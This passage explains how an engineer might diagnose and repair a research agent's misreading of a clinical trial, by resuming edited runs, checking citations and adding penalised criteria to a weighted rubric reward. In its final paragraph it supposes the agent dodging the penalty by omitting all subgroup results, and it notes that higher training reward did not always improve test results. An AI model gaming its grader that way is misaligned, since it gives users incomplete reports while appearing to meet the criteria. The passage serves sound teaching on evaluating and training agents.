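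In the trained agent's log, the engineer can see that the agent opened the trial and then wrote "this trial shows that iron helps non-anaemic adults", which rules out a failure to find the paper. But the misreading may not have caused the wrong conclusion, since the agent could have relied on an earlier web page or on something it learned in training.

To test whether a misreading caused the error in the report, the engineer can return to that point in the run, correct the sentence and let the agent continue. The agent's choices vary from run to run, so one attempt proves little. Suppose the report is wrong in 18 of 20 continuations with the original sentence and in 3 of 20 with the corrected one. The misreading then explains most of the error. If the report is still wrong in 17 of 20 after the correction, the engineer has to look for another cause. The test requires being able to edit and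 resume the run, which customers of a commercial agent usually can't do.

The engineer can also edit a trained agent's prompt, but the agent has no separate reading step that must follow the new instruction, and the change may affect when it searches or stops. A check on the finished report is easier to keep separate. Shao and colleagues' agent cites the passage behind each claim, so a person or another model can compare the two without knowing how the agent reached its conclusion. Since February 2026, users of OpenAI's deep research can also limit searches to trusted sites and interrupt a run to correct its direction. Limiting the sites would not help here, because the trial was sound.

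Retraining could make such misreadings less common. Shao and colleagues score a report with

score = Σ wₖjₖ / Σ positive wₖ

where jₖ is a grading model's judgement of how well the report fits criterion k, from 0 to 1, and wₖ is the criterion's weight. A negative weight penalises unwanted behaviour. If a report fully meets two criteria with a weight of 1 each, it scores 1. Adding a criterion with a weight of −1 for applying a result to the wrong group would lower the misleading report's score to 0.5. During training, another model reads the agent's attempts and proposes new criteria, including negative ones for behaviour such as copying text.

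This repair works only if the grading model detects the misreading, and it may affect other behaviour, as the changes to OneRec's reward did. An agent could avoid the penalty by leaving out all subgroup results. Shao and colleagues also found that a higher reward in training did not always improve test results. The engineer would therefore need to test the retrained agent on new trials with subgroup findings, and on ordinary questions that the old agent answered well.
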